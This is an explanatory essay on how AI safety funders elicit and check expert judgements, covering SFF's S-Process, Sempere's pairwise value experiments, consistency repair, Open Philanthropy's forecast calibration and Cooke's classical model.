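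Another weakness is that an honest recommender can lose out to a strategic one. Suppose Ada pretends the evaluations lab is worthless because she knows Ben will fund it. The theory group then gets $250,000, the training programme $175,000 and the lab $75,000. By her true values Ada is about 5% better off, while Ben is about 14% worse off. Habryka gives this as a reason for the funder to move last, since Tallinn can look for such tactics and cut a recommender's share. That only works if he can recognise them, and a low value for a good lab could just as well be sincere. Mowshowitz reports that temptations were everywhere in 2021 but that everyone tried hard to resist them. The recommenders' restraint may therefore do more than the algorithm to prevent strategic reporting.

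The default curves gave applicants an incentive to ask for more money. On these curves, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line from the first useful dollar to the last. Suppose a recommender stops funding when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. An applicant who can use up to $1 million then gets $500,000, while an equally good one who can use only $100,000 gets $50,000. Mowshowitz regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians whose work he was excited to fund, and blamed the default curves and the modest size of its request.

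Recommenders could bend the line, and SFF planned to let them draw any curve that never rises. Even such a curve could not represent a project that achieves little until it has enough money to hire a full team. Some of the security work in the IAPS survey may be like this. A recommender who wanted to give such a project $5 million would have to enter a curve they did not believe.

Recommenders also had little time because they had other jobs. Usually only one of them investigated an applicant in any depth, for a few hours at most. According to Mowshowitz, some six- and seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little, and the group relied on reputations it already knew. He thought this was one reason most of the money went to organisations that openly belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. He recommended hiring assistants to research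 every applicant before the recommenders began. Despite these problems, he considered the round an unusually virtuous example of its kind, and he served again in 2024 and 2025.

Habryka also criticizes SFF's process, though he was planning a rival platform when he did so. He thinks it is absurd that SFF wants every recommender to read every application, when a specialist in AI could leave biology to someone else. However, *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* requires recommenders only to skim each eligible application. He also thinks one round a year is too slow and would prefer one every quarter.

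A marginal value can go out of date before a grant is paid, because it depends on what other funders have already given. Applications for SFF's 2026 main round closed in April, and SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September. In between, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in a single month. If some of that went to the same applicants, the value of giving them another dollar changed before SFF's money could reach them. Speculation Grants help, since applicants usually receive them within a month of approval, but the people who make them have not taken part in the discussion.

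### Recommenders with ties to applicants

The people who know AI safety groups well enough to judge them are often their colleagues, friends or former employers. In 2021 recommenders declared such ties when they first looked through the applications, and the group voted on each declared tie at its first meeting. A recommender with a conflict of interest could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise had to stay out of the discussion, and could not give the applicant money.

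Applicants lose less from this than they would under majority voting, since any other recommender can fund them instead, but they can still lose money. The group decided that Mowshowitz had a conflict over Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a website he often writes for. On reflection he agreed, although he believed the decision had cost Lightcone a fair amount of money. Applicants with many friends on the panel can therefore end up worse off than those with one or two admirers who hardly know them.

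The rule also can't remove every indirect advantage. If Ada runs the training programme, she can't fund it, but she can pay for other things Ben wants, which leaves him more to give to her programme. She might do this innocently, because she agrees with Ben about the lab.

Recommenders can have close ties to the organizations they evaluate. In the 2025 round, two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. If the 2021 rule still applied, neither could give MIRI anything, and the $46,000 it received from the Main Track came from the other four. Almost all the rest of MIRI's funding in that round came from the Freedom Track. A funder who excluded everyone with such ties would have fewer conflicts of interest on the panel but would lose some of the people who know the field best.

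### A value without a range

A marginal value function gives one number for each dollar, with no uncertainty interval, so someone who has worked with a team for years and someone who has skimmed its application can draw identical curves.

In theory this loses nothing for a funder who cares only about the expected benefit, if recommenders enter the mean of what they believe. But a recommender who thinks of the typical outcome would draw the same curve for programmes A and B from the earlier example, and nobody could tell from the curve whether it showed medians or means. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates for different applicants should differ by orders of magnitude, but nobody in his round entered numbers like that, and he describes what they did as closer to ranking. If he is right, the curves probably understate the value of the best applicants, and the algorithm spreads the money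 too evenly.

The missing ranges also make it harder to see where more investigation would help. The software can find applicants on which recommenders disagree, but not one to which all six gave a 5 while privately thinking the truth could be anywhere from 1 to 50. A few hours of research on that applicant might be more useful than on one that two well-informed people have debated for an entire meeting.

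No one can score the functions afterwards either, because a recommender's points have no unit and describe the good that money would do rather than an event that either happens or doesn't. When Tallinn decides how far to defer to a recommender in the next round, he can go by their reasoning and his own opinion of their past grants, but he has no record of how accurate their numbers were.

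## Comparing projects directly, and making the answers consistent and checkable

A ratio is easier to interpret than an SFF recommender's points, which have no unit. An evaluator who thinks grant A is worth three times as much as grant B should be equally happy to see one grant like A or three like B.

Supporters of relative estimates argue that people can often judge a ratio when they cannot judge an absolute amount. A researcher who has followed two interpretability teams for years may be confident that one is about three times as valuable as the other, yet have no idea whether either lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.01% or 0.0001%.

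Experts can also use a ratio to express knowledge that absolute estimates lose. Much of the uncertainty about two similar grants is shared, as it is for one programme at several budgets. Suppose grant A is worth between 1 and 100 units, and grant B pays for the same kind of work by a team three times the size, so its range is 3 to 300. Treating the two ranges as independent would give A a 29% chance of being the better grant. An expert avoids this mistake by saying that B is worth 2.5 to 3.5 times as much as A.

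Ratios between grants that address the same danger also stay the same when the unit changes, for example from percentage points of risk to expected lives saved. They may still change if the funder's values change. A funder who comes to worry more about people seizing power with AI, and less about misaligned AI, will value some governance projects more highly relative to interpretability.

Ratio questions are harder to answer than "which is better?", and *a peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* warns that they may leave some respondents unsure how to answer. The idea dates back at least to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

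### Six researchers and fifteen documents

Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has tested relative estimates of the value of research and of AI safety grants. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (Sempere, 2021) describes a small web app in which the user sees two items at a time and estimates how many times more valuable one is than the other. Sempere preferred varying the pairs to comparing everything with one fixed item, because with a fixed item each of the others gets only one number and contradictions never show up.

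His own answers were inconsistent. He valued one document at about 50 times another, and a third at 100 times the first, which implies that the third is worth 5,000 times the second. When asked to compare those two directly, he had put the ratio at about 1,000. He had also valued the same items in an earlier version of the app and got quite different numbers, so he suggested repeating the exercise with the same person to measure the noise.

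The app chooses pairs with a sorting procedure that needs at most 45 comparisons for 15 items, out of 105 possible pairs. It skips any pair whose order is already implied by earlier answers, so users cannot say that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Skipping these pairs saves time, but it also hides a kind of contradiction that would reveal a careless judge.

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare the value of 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. Their rankings were fairly similar, but their estimates of how much the documents differed in value were not. Fin Moorhouse's answers spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he valued his top document at about 130,000 times his bottom one. Gavin Leech's spanned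 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain of documents multiplied to a ratio of 400 between the first and last, but he gave a ratio of 33 when he compared those two directly. Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly was, but for one pair his answers implied a ratio of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

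Sempere had hoped to treat the group's average as a best guess at the truth and build forecasts on it, but the results made him more sceptical. Each participant had spent only one to two hours, or four to eight minutes per document, and might have done better with more time. Linch Zhang, one of the six, commented that he has very little intuition for the impact of research unless he has thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on whether a few specific consequences occur.

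### Six researchers and nine grants

Sempere's next experiment was closer to a funder's problem. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, published in 2022, covered all nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. Enough time had passed to see some of what each had achieved. Six researchers took part, all friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted and who knew something about AI safety.

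He asked for the counterfactual value of each grant in hindsight, in the form "grant A is x to y times as valuable as grant B", where x and y are the ends of a 90% interval. The participants read a briefing on the grants, then made estimates both with the app and with a tree. For the tree, they compared each grant with another in the same category, and then compared the categories with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.

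The relative values in the tree can also be converted to absolute units. One participant thought that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%, so a grant twice as valuable would reduce it by 0.06%.

Five of the six used both methods, which gives 45 pairs of intervals for the same grant from the same person.

| Grant | Amount | Researchers (out of 5) whose two intervals did not overlap |
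|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, security of machine learning | $100,000 | 4 |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 | 3 |
| Oxford University, global politics of AI (GovAI) | $429,770 | 2 |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, scholarships | Not given | 2 |
| MIRI, AI safety retraining | $150,000 | 2 |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | 2 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | 2 |
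| Open Phil AI Fellowship | $1,135,000 | 1 |
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | 1 |

In 19 of the 45 cases (42%), the two intervals did not overlap, so at least one of them must have missed the true value. A well-calibrated 90% interval misses 10% of the time, so two such intervals should fail to overlap in at most 20% of cases. The participants' intervals were therefore too narrow, whatever the grants were really worth. One researcher's intervals did not overlap for six of nine grants, while another's did not overlap for only one.

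After seeing their two sets of results side by side, the participants gave a single best guess for each grant. Many attributed most of the total value to one grant and considered several others close to worthless. One researcher attributed 71% of the total value to the GovAI grant, 3.3 times as much as to the scholarships, which ranked second.

The group then discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again, and this time they mostly agreed. On a scale where all the grants together were worth about 100, the widest of the six final intervals for the GovAI grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and the narrowest from 48 to 90. Another ran from −16 to 54. All six intervals include the values from 48 to 54.

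This is a weak test of agreement, because an interval from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost anything. Participants also now divided about 100 points among the grants instead of comparing pairs, so they could no longer differ by many orders of magnitude about the best ones. One participant thought the agreement came mainly from people moving points around and had little to do with the earlier comparisons. Sempere treats the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, though he accepts that social pressure may have contributed. Participants could also have come to share an error by talking to one another.

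He acknowledges other flaws. His briefing contained some of his opinions, which may have pulled the estimates towards his. He did not make clear whether he wanted a range for a grant's actual value or its expected value, and he suspects this is one reason the ranges were narrow. He combined answers with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), which does not work when some of them are negative. The discussion was about a month after the first estimates, and one researcher only read the notes from it. Some participants gave 80% intervals or medians instead of what he had asked for, and his summary lists means from before the discussion alongside medians from after it.

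The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, including Sempere's own time, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere guessed that funders connected with effective altruism made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could evaluate them all this way. That would be a small expense compared with the sums granted, but the estimates would be no better than the experiment's.

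### Modelling the path to impact

For important decisions, Sempere now recommends explicitly modeling how a grant would make the world safer. His example is GovAI, whose work might help if a company it has influenced builds AGI. He first makes a quick single-number guess for each step, then replaces these guesses with ranges.

| Step | Single guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% |
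| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | 5 percentage points | 0.1 to 10 percentage points |

Multiplying the single guesses gives

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

or a reduction in existential risk of about 0.16 percentage points. Sempere reports 0.081, exactly half as much. He seems to have also multiplied by the 50% chance that AGI would go well without GovAI. That chance doesn't belong in the product, since the 5 points are already the difference between 50% and 55%.

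The version with ranges contains a larger error. He reports a mean of 0.52 percentage points, but the ranges he lists give a mean of about 0.05. With the corrected figures, using ranges lowers the estimate by about two-thirds, rather than raising it sixfold as his figures imply. The estimate falls mainly because he had become less optimistic about GovAI's influence when he wrote down a range for it.

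His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds after both corrections. He cites an argument by Zhang that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk reduction, which makes even 0.05 points worth at least $500 million. But the model estimates the value of GovAI as a whole, not of a single $430,000 grant. The guess of 5 percentage points is based mostly on one fact, that GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, had taken a senior position at DeepMind, and Sempere thinks the true value could be below 0.5 points. The model also leaves out the people GovAI has trained for work elsewhere, who may matter more.

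Readers can raise all these objections because the steps are visible. Someone who thinks the chance of AGI first appearing in Britain is 3% can change that number and see the result fall to a tenth of what it was. If a researcher simply gives GovAI 71 points out of 100, others can disagree, but they can't tell which assumption they disagree with or spot a mistake in the researcher's mental arithmetic.

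The disadvantage is the time it takes. GovAI had published a clear account of how its work was supposed to help, but few recipients of small grants have one. So Sempere would keep quick relative estimates for minor decisions and for finding where evaluators disagree.

### Finding and repairing a contradiction

Suppose an expert says project A is worth 3 times as much as project B, B is worth 4 times as much as project C, and A is worth 5 times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 12 times as much as C, which is 2.4 times the expert's direct estimate.

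The analyst should show this to the expert first, because one of the answers may be a typing error or come from a misreading. If the expert still can't say which is wrong, the analyst can look for the set of values that fits all three answers best. Logarithms make this easier because they turn ratios into differences. With a, b and c as the logarithms of the three values, least squares finds the values that make this sum as small as possible:

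(a − b − ln 3)² + (b − c − ln 4)² + (a − c − ln 5)²

There is a shortcut when the expert has compared every pair, which Garinei, Piccioni and colleagues (2021), in *R&D evaluation methodology based on group-AHP with uncertainty*, use to score research projects. The fitted value of each project is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the projects, including itself:

A = (1 × 3 × 5)^(1/3) = 2.47

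B = (1/3 × 1 × 4)^(1/3) = 1.10

C = (1/5 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.37

| Comparison | Expert's ratio | Fitted ratio | Leftover error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 2.24 | Factor of 1.34 |
| B to C | 4 | 2.99 | Factor of 1.34 |
| A to C | 5 | 6.69 | Factor of 1.34 |

The fitted ratios are consistent, since 2.24 × 2.99 = 6.69 apart from rounding. But the method spreads the contradiction evenly over the three answers, so the leftover errors don't show which answer caused it.

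A fourth project, D, can help the analyst find which comparison to ask about again. Suppose the expert also says that A, B and C are worth 24, 8 and 2 times as much as D. These answers agree with A being worth 3 times B and B 4 times C, but they imply that A is worth 12 times C, not 5. In the new fit, A is worth 7.7 times C, so the expert's answer of 5 is off by a factor of 1.55, while no other answer is off by more than 1.25.

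Four projects have only six pairs, but 30 projects have 435, more than anyone will compare. *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method* (2023) notes that researchers have extended the method to incomplete sets of comparisons. An analyst could ask for comparisons of perhaps 60 pairs, chosen so that every project appears in several loops.

Garinei and colleagues describe a common rule for how much contradiction to accept. It comes from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for making decisions by comparing options in pairs, and it accepts answers that are less than 10% as inconsistent as random ones. By a formula they quote for this test, the A, B and C answers narrowly pass, even though they contradict each other by a factor of 2.4. Garinei and colleagues mention that critics object to the rule because it accepts contradictory judgements. A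 funder would do better to look at the factor itself and ask whether an error of that size could change a grant.

The standard answer scale for this process also creates contradictions, because it stops at 9. An expert who thinks A is worth 5 times B and B is worth 5 times C cannot enter 25 when comparing A with C. The researchers in Sempere's experiments often gave ratios in the hundreds or thousands, so the scale is unsuitable for judging research.

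### When several people's ratios go into one fit

Deep Funding, a scheme that divides money among software projects for the Ethereum blockchain, has used ratio comparisons on a larger scale. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, written by the developer of its later interface, concludes that jurors in the trial exaggerated differences about threefold. Their median answer was that one project was worth 5 times another, but the median ratio was only 1.8 under the project values that best fit all the answers together.

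Disagreement alone could explain most of that gap. The jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project was more valuable. Two jurors would disagree that often if each picked the better project 72% of the time. If every juror also always answered "5 times", averaging the logarithms of their answers would give a ratio of about 2, even if the true ratio were 5. So an analyst who finds small fitted ratios should look at the individual answers before telling experts to be more cautious.

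According to the *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), by a volunteer on the project, two jurors picked the same winner 89% of the time among general software libraries, which varied widely in importance, but only 63% of the time among Ethereum's own core projects, which were more alike. The samples were small, at 28 and 60 pairs of votes respectively. Still, the lower figure is probably the better guide for a safety funder, who usually has to choose among serious applicants.

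The same analysis found little sign that longer thought improved the answers. The median time between votes was 2.8 minutes for the core projects and 1.3 minutes for the libraries. Nobody knew the projects' true value, so the analysis could show only that slower jurors gave similar answers. A few minutes is also much less than an expert would need to build a model like the one for GovAI.

### Checks on probabilities

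Experts can contradict themselves in probabilities as well. The simplest checks compare a total probability with the conditional probabilities that make it up.

Suppose an expert gives a detection programme a 45% chance of reaching its milestone. Later in the interview, the same expert puts the chance that AI systems will do most safety experiments by 2028 at 25%. The expert gives the programme a 60% chance of success if they do and a 20% chance if they do not. The total should then be

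0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30

which is 30%, not 45%. The expert may be too optimistic about the programme, or may believe more strongly in automated research than the 25% suggests. At 62.5%, the answers would fit together. The analyst has to ask, because the two explanations have different consequences for the other programmes in the portfolio.

The analyst can also ask for the chance that two events both happen. If an expert gives a method a 30% chance of working and a 50% chance that companies adopt it if it works, the chance of both must be 15%. An expert who answers 25% when asked about both has probably pictured the successful outcome too vividly.

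Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, scored ten checks of this kind on a common measure, the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For example, someone who gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance would pay 60 cents for a promise of $1 if the first wins, and another 60 cents for the same promise on the second. A bettor who sells both promises collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. This measure lets an analyst add up different kinds of contradictions.

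Contradictory probabilities can be repaired in more than one way, and the choice affects the result. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts. Amira gives a pandemic in a certain year a 50% chance and no pandemic 10%, which leaves 40% unaccounted for. Scaling both numbers up in proportion raises her chance of a pandemic to 83%, while adding 20 points to each raises it to 70%. Averaging her answers with those of Benito, who gives 20% and 60%, does not remove the contradiction, since the averages are 35% and 35%, which add up to only 70%. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* makes the same point with three judges, one of whom thinks two events are more likely to both happen than one of them is to happen at all.

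### Should consistent experts count for more?

An analyst could give more weight to experts who contradict themselves less. If one expert's leftover errors on the logarithmic scale are typically half the size of another's, the usual statistical rule for noisy measurements would give the first expert four times the weight. This is attractive for safety research because the analyst can set the weights without waiting years for a programme to succeed or fail.

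Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, using questions whose answers were already known. The more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were of little use in predicting accuracy. These forecasters ranged from small models to some of the strongest available. Safety researchers on a panel differ much less in ability, so consistency would probably be less effective at separating good judges from bad ones.

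Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that used related questions to remove its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had designed it for, but not on others, and its forecasts did not become more accurate. People could also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. An expert who knows that consistent experts get more influence can give the first two ratios in a triangle and calculate the third. Leech's care made his answers look more consistent, but it gave him no new information about the documents.

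Nobody appears to have tried such weights on judgements of safety research. For now, it seems more sensible to use the checks during the interview, while the expert can still explain or change an answer.

Perfectly consistent answers can still be badly wrong, because a mistaken opinion about one project does not create a contradiction. Suppose the true ratios are A = 3B, B = 4C and A = 12C, and an expert overrates A tenfold. The expert says A = 30B, B = 4C and A = 120C, which is perfectly consistent because 30 × 4 = 120. Consistency checks reveal noise in single comparisons, but they can't detect a bias that affects a project in every comparison, or one that affects a whole category of research. An expert who says that all projects are equally valuable will also pass, and so would get the greatest weight if experts were weighted by consistency.

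### What to publish, and under whose name

Both mistakes in the GovAI estimate were found only because Sempere had published his inputs and code. An organiser who wants others to check an elicitation has to publish more than the final ranking.

The exact questions are the easiest part to publish. Some participants in Sempere's study of documents did not know what he meant by "value", for example whether to subtract what would have happened anyway. Readers who see the wording can judge how much such confusion might have affected the answers.

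The organiser should also publish each person's answers as they were before any averaging or repair. Sempere put the raw data for the documents online, so anyone can find Yagudin's 400 and 33, which can't be seen in the group average. A reader of the grants experiment noticed that one researcher's final interval for the fellowship programme, 250 to 320, did not contain their own median of 35. For Deep Funding, the volunteer published the analysis code, but the jurors' answers were not yet public, so outsiders could not verify the 63% and 89%.

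Written reasons make it possible to argue with an estimate. One commenter on the study of documents defended rating *Superintelligence*, a book about advanced AI, as a hundred billion times more valuable than a short wiki entry. The commenter argued that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new ideas. Others can then ask whether new ideas really multiply the value of readership in this way, instead of dismissing the ratio as absurd.

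A model that anyone can run helps the experts as well as outsiders. One Deep Funding juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other answers, this gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money. The juror could not see this result and may not have wanted it. If the software shows experts the budget that their answers imply, they can correct their answers before the money is distributed. Somebody must also keep the model running. By November 2023, a reader had reported that the link to Sempere's app no longer worked.

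Experts may be less candid in public when they have personal ties to the people they judge. Someone who thinks that a grant to a colleague achieved nothing may not want to say so in print under their own name, and anonymity makes it easier.

Sempere has published answers both with and without names. In the study of documents, all six participants let him publish their answers under their names. Readers could see that Zhang considered one of his own posts quite valuable when others did not, but valued another of his pieces less than most of the group did. In the grants experiment, where participants were judging organisations and people, Sempere identified the answers by number, and one of the six participants did not want to be named at all. With so few participants, a colleague may still recognise someone by an opinion or a turn of phrase.

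To check answers for consistency, readers only need to know which ones came from the same person. An organiser can give each expert a code, publish all answers and reasons under it, and keep the code from year to year so that each expert builds a track record. Conflicts of interest are harder to handle, because readers can't tell from a code whether an expert used to work for the applicant. The organiser could mark each answer from someone with a tie to the applicant, but if the applicant has only three former employees, the mark may identify the person. In such cases the funder can know the names and leave them out of the published version.

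## Whether experts can predict what research will achieve

A track record is only useful if events eventually show which judgements were right, and sceptics of elicitation doubt that this ever happens for AI safety research. People become good at predicting when they do it often and soon learn how wrong they were, as weather forecasters do. A grantmaker who backs an interpretability project may wait years for its main result and never find out whether it made a catastrophe less likely. Twenty years of this work could make the grantmaker much more confident without making them much better at predicting. Asking them for numbers might even do harm, because a board will probably trust "2.4 units per million dollars" more than "this looks promising", even if both come from the same hunch.

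Past long-range forecasts offer little reassurance that experts can predict what research will achieve. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and even for the precise ones it can be hard to find out what happened.

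### Knowing a subject and predicting it

The engineer Granger Morgan, who has conducted many elicitations himself, makes a more careful version of this argument. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he writes that experts' probabilities can be a valuable addition to other evidence, but that experts can make informed predictions only on some topics. In the slides for a related talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. He is more doubtful the more a question depends on how people and societies behave, rather than on matters of fact with well-tested models.

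Some questions about safety research suit expert prediction much better than others. How many altered models a detection method will find is largely a technical question. Whether AI companies will adopt the method depends on competition and regulation, and whether its adoption will prevent a catastrophe depends on many other factors as well. A funder can therefore reasonably ask specialists how well the method will work without trusting their predictions about whether it will prevent a catastrophe.

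Morgan's slides also show why experience matters. He imagines asking a colleague how long a drive to the airport could take at most. The colleague says 45 minutes, but when Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65. He can correct his estimate because he has made the trip many times. A safety researcher can't do the same, having no past $10 million programmes to remember that measurably reduced risk.

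Experience and careful measurement don't guarantee accurate uncertainty ranges. Morgan notes that for more than two decades, the published ranges around the recommended speed of light did not include the value that physicists now consider best. Since physicists can be overconfident about a constant they measure repeatedly, safety researchers should expect to be overconfident about returns that nobody has measured.

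Morgan still prefers numbers to words. When members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could mean varied by four orders of magnitude. He would not use elicitation as a cheap substitute for doing the research, but he thinks it can help when a decision must be made before the research is finished. Safety funders are usually in this position.

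### Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants

Funders can check some outcomes of a grant within a year or two. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has asked its staff to predict such outcomes when they recommend a grant. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the organisation's causes and had scored 743 as true or false.

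He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% prediction scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it comes true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217.

This score has three parts. Suppose, for example, that a grantmaker gives ten predictions an 80% chance and seven come true, and gives another ten a 20% chance and three come true.

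Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Here the gap is 10 percentage points in both groups, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution measures how well the grantmaker separates events that will happen from events that won't. Half of the twenty events happened, and the groups' rates of 70% and 30% are each 20 percentage points from that overall rate, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Base-rate uncertainty measures how hard the events would be to predict if you knew only the overall rate, and is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

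Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a talk from June 2022, splits the organisation's score in this way.

| Part | Example | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Minus resolution | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Plus base-rate uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Brier score | 0.220 | 0.217 |

The staff were well calibrated overall but not very good at telling successes from failures. Sorting the predictions into two equal piles, with 69% of one and 31% of the other coming true, would give the same resolution. This is useful to a funder, but it removes only about 15% of the base-rate uncertainty.

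Prieto relays a colleague's explanation that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but need more information about each grant to improve resolution. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, so longer investigations might improve them.

Events that staff considered at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight such predictions, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. A quarter of all predictions scored worse than a 50% guess would have, but the same would be true of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 75%, so it is not a sign of poor judgement. It is more worrying that staff did not seem to become more accurate over time, because feedback is supposed to improve accuracy.

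The greatest weakness is that the person who made a prediction usually also scored it. Many predictions concern details that only this person knows, so an outsider could not easily score them. If staff had generously scored as successes about 60 failed predictions made with 70% confidence, that alone would explain the organisation's whole advantage over always predicting 50%. Staff had also scored only 55% of the predictions that had come due.

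Even an accurate prediction may be little help in judging a grant's value. Prieto's examples of predictions include whether a grantee will hire certain staff, whether a trusted expert will consider its work "very good", and whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant. A safety organisation could meet all of these expectations without making AI safer. The overall score also combines safety grants with grants for work on topics such as farm animals. A quarter of the focus areas scored 0.25 or worse, so the average is a poor guide to any one area.

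GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, has since examined its own forecasts. It had results for 198 of the 660 grant-related forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. It described its score as reasonable but thought its use of forecasting still needed a lot of work.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Forecasts of experiments are closer to what a research funder needs, and researchers can check them without relying on the forecaster. In one large test, 208 academic experts predicted how hard people would work at a task under 15 arrangements, some of which involved payment. The average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts.

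*Predicting experimental results* reports that full professors' predictions were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors', and that researchers with more citations did no better than others. Experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the arrangements. The ranking result should worry a funder who mainly wants experts to rank research areas.

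Predicting the results of such experiments is also easier than predicting returns to safety research, because the experts knew exactly what the experimenters would do and the result was a number available soon afterwards. The same is true of the replication forecasts discussed earlier, which groups made with the IDEA protocol. A funder who backs a safety team for three years doesn't know which experiments it will run, and the most valuable result may be one that nobody planned.

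The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has tried using forecasts to assess whole research proposals. In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin describe how reviewers on the forecasting site Metaculus assessed proposals in the life sciences. For each of a proposal's two defined outcomes, reviewers estimated the chance that it would happen if the project received funding. They also rated its impact on science and on society from 1 to 10, where each extra point meant twice the impact, and gave ranges for the impact. The plan was for a panel of specialists to judge the actual impact after the project.

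This design separates errors about a project's chance of success from errors about how valuable that success would be, which a single rating would combine. But the feedback on impact would itself consist of opinions. The pilot also relied on the assumption that none of the projects would succeed without the funding. That might suit the unusual projects it covered, but it would be a poor assumption for safety research that AI companies also do.

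A funder who copies the method should correct two errors in its arithmetic. First, the published formula multiplies the probability by the impact score, when it should use the impact itself. Under that formula, a 20% chance of an outcome rated 10 counts for 2, and a 60% chance of one rated 5 counts for 3. But on a scale where each point doubles the impact, the first outcome has 32 times the impact of the second, so the 20% chance is worth more than ten times as much as the 60% chance. Second, the simplified formula for two outcomes wrongly subtracts the value of achieving both. Two independent outcomes worth 10 units each, each with a 50% chance, have a total expected value of 10 units, but the formula gives 5.

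Experts have a poor record with technology forecasts, which cover longer periods. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts find many of them inaccurate and often seriously overconfident, with true values too often outside the stated ranges. Energy experts' failure to foresee cheap solar power fits this pattern.

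Forecasts of AI progress can be checked quickly against benchmark results, but they can test only an expert's assumptions about timing and aren't a direct test of estimated returns to safety research. An expert who underestimates how fast models will improve may still be right about which safety projects are most promising. Faster progress could lower the value of safety research by making a method obsolete before anyone uses it, or raise it by providing AI systems that complete the research sooner. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may also know little about what limits an interpretability team.

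### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

If some experts are much better than others and their reputations don't show it, the analyst can test them. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for this called the classical model. Experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. The analyst then gives more weight on the questions of interest to experts who did well on the seed questions.

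For each quantity, experts state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These numbers create four ranges, and the true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the 95th another 45%, and above the 95th the remaining 5%. The analyst counts how many true values actually fall in each range. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula for turning these counts into a calibration score:

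D = 2M × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges

M is the number of seed questions, s is the observed share of true values in a range, and p is the expected share. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose Cora answers ten seed questions, and the four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. Then

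D = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89

A perfectly calibrated expert would get at least 0.89 about 83% of the time, so Cora's calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions.

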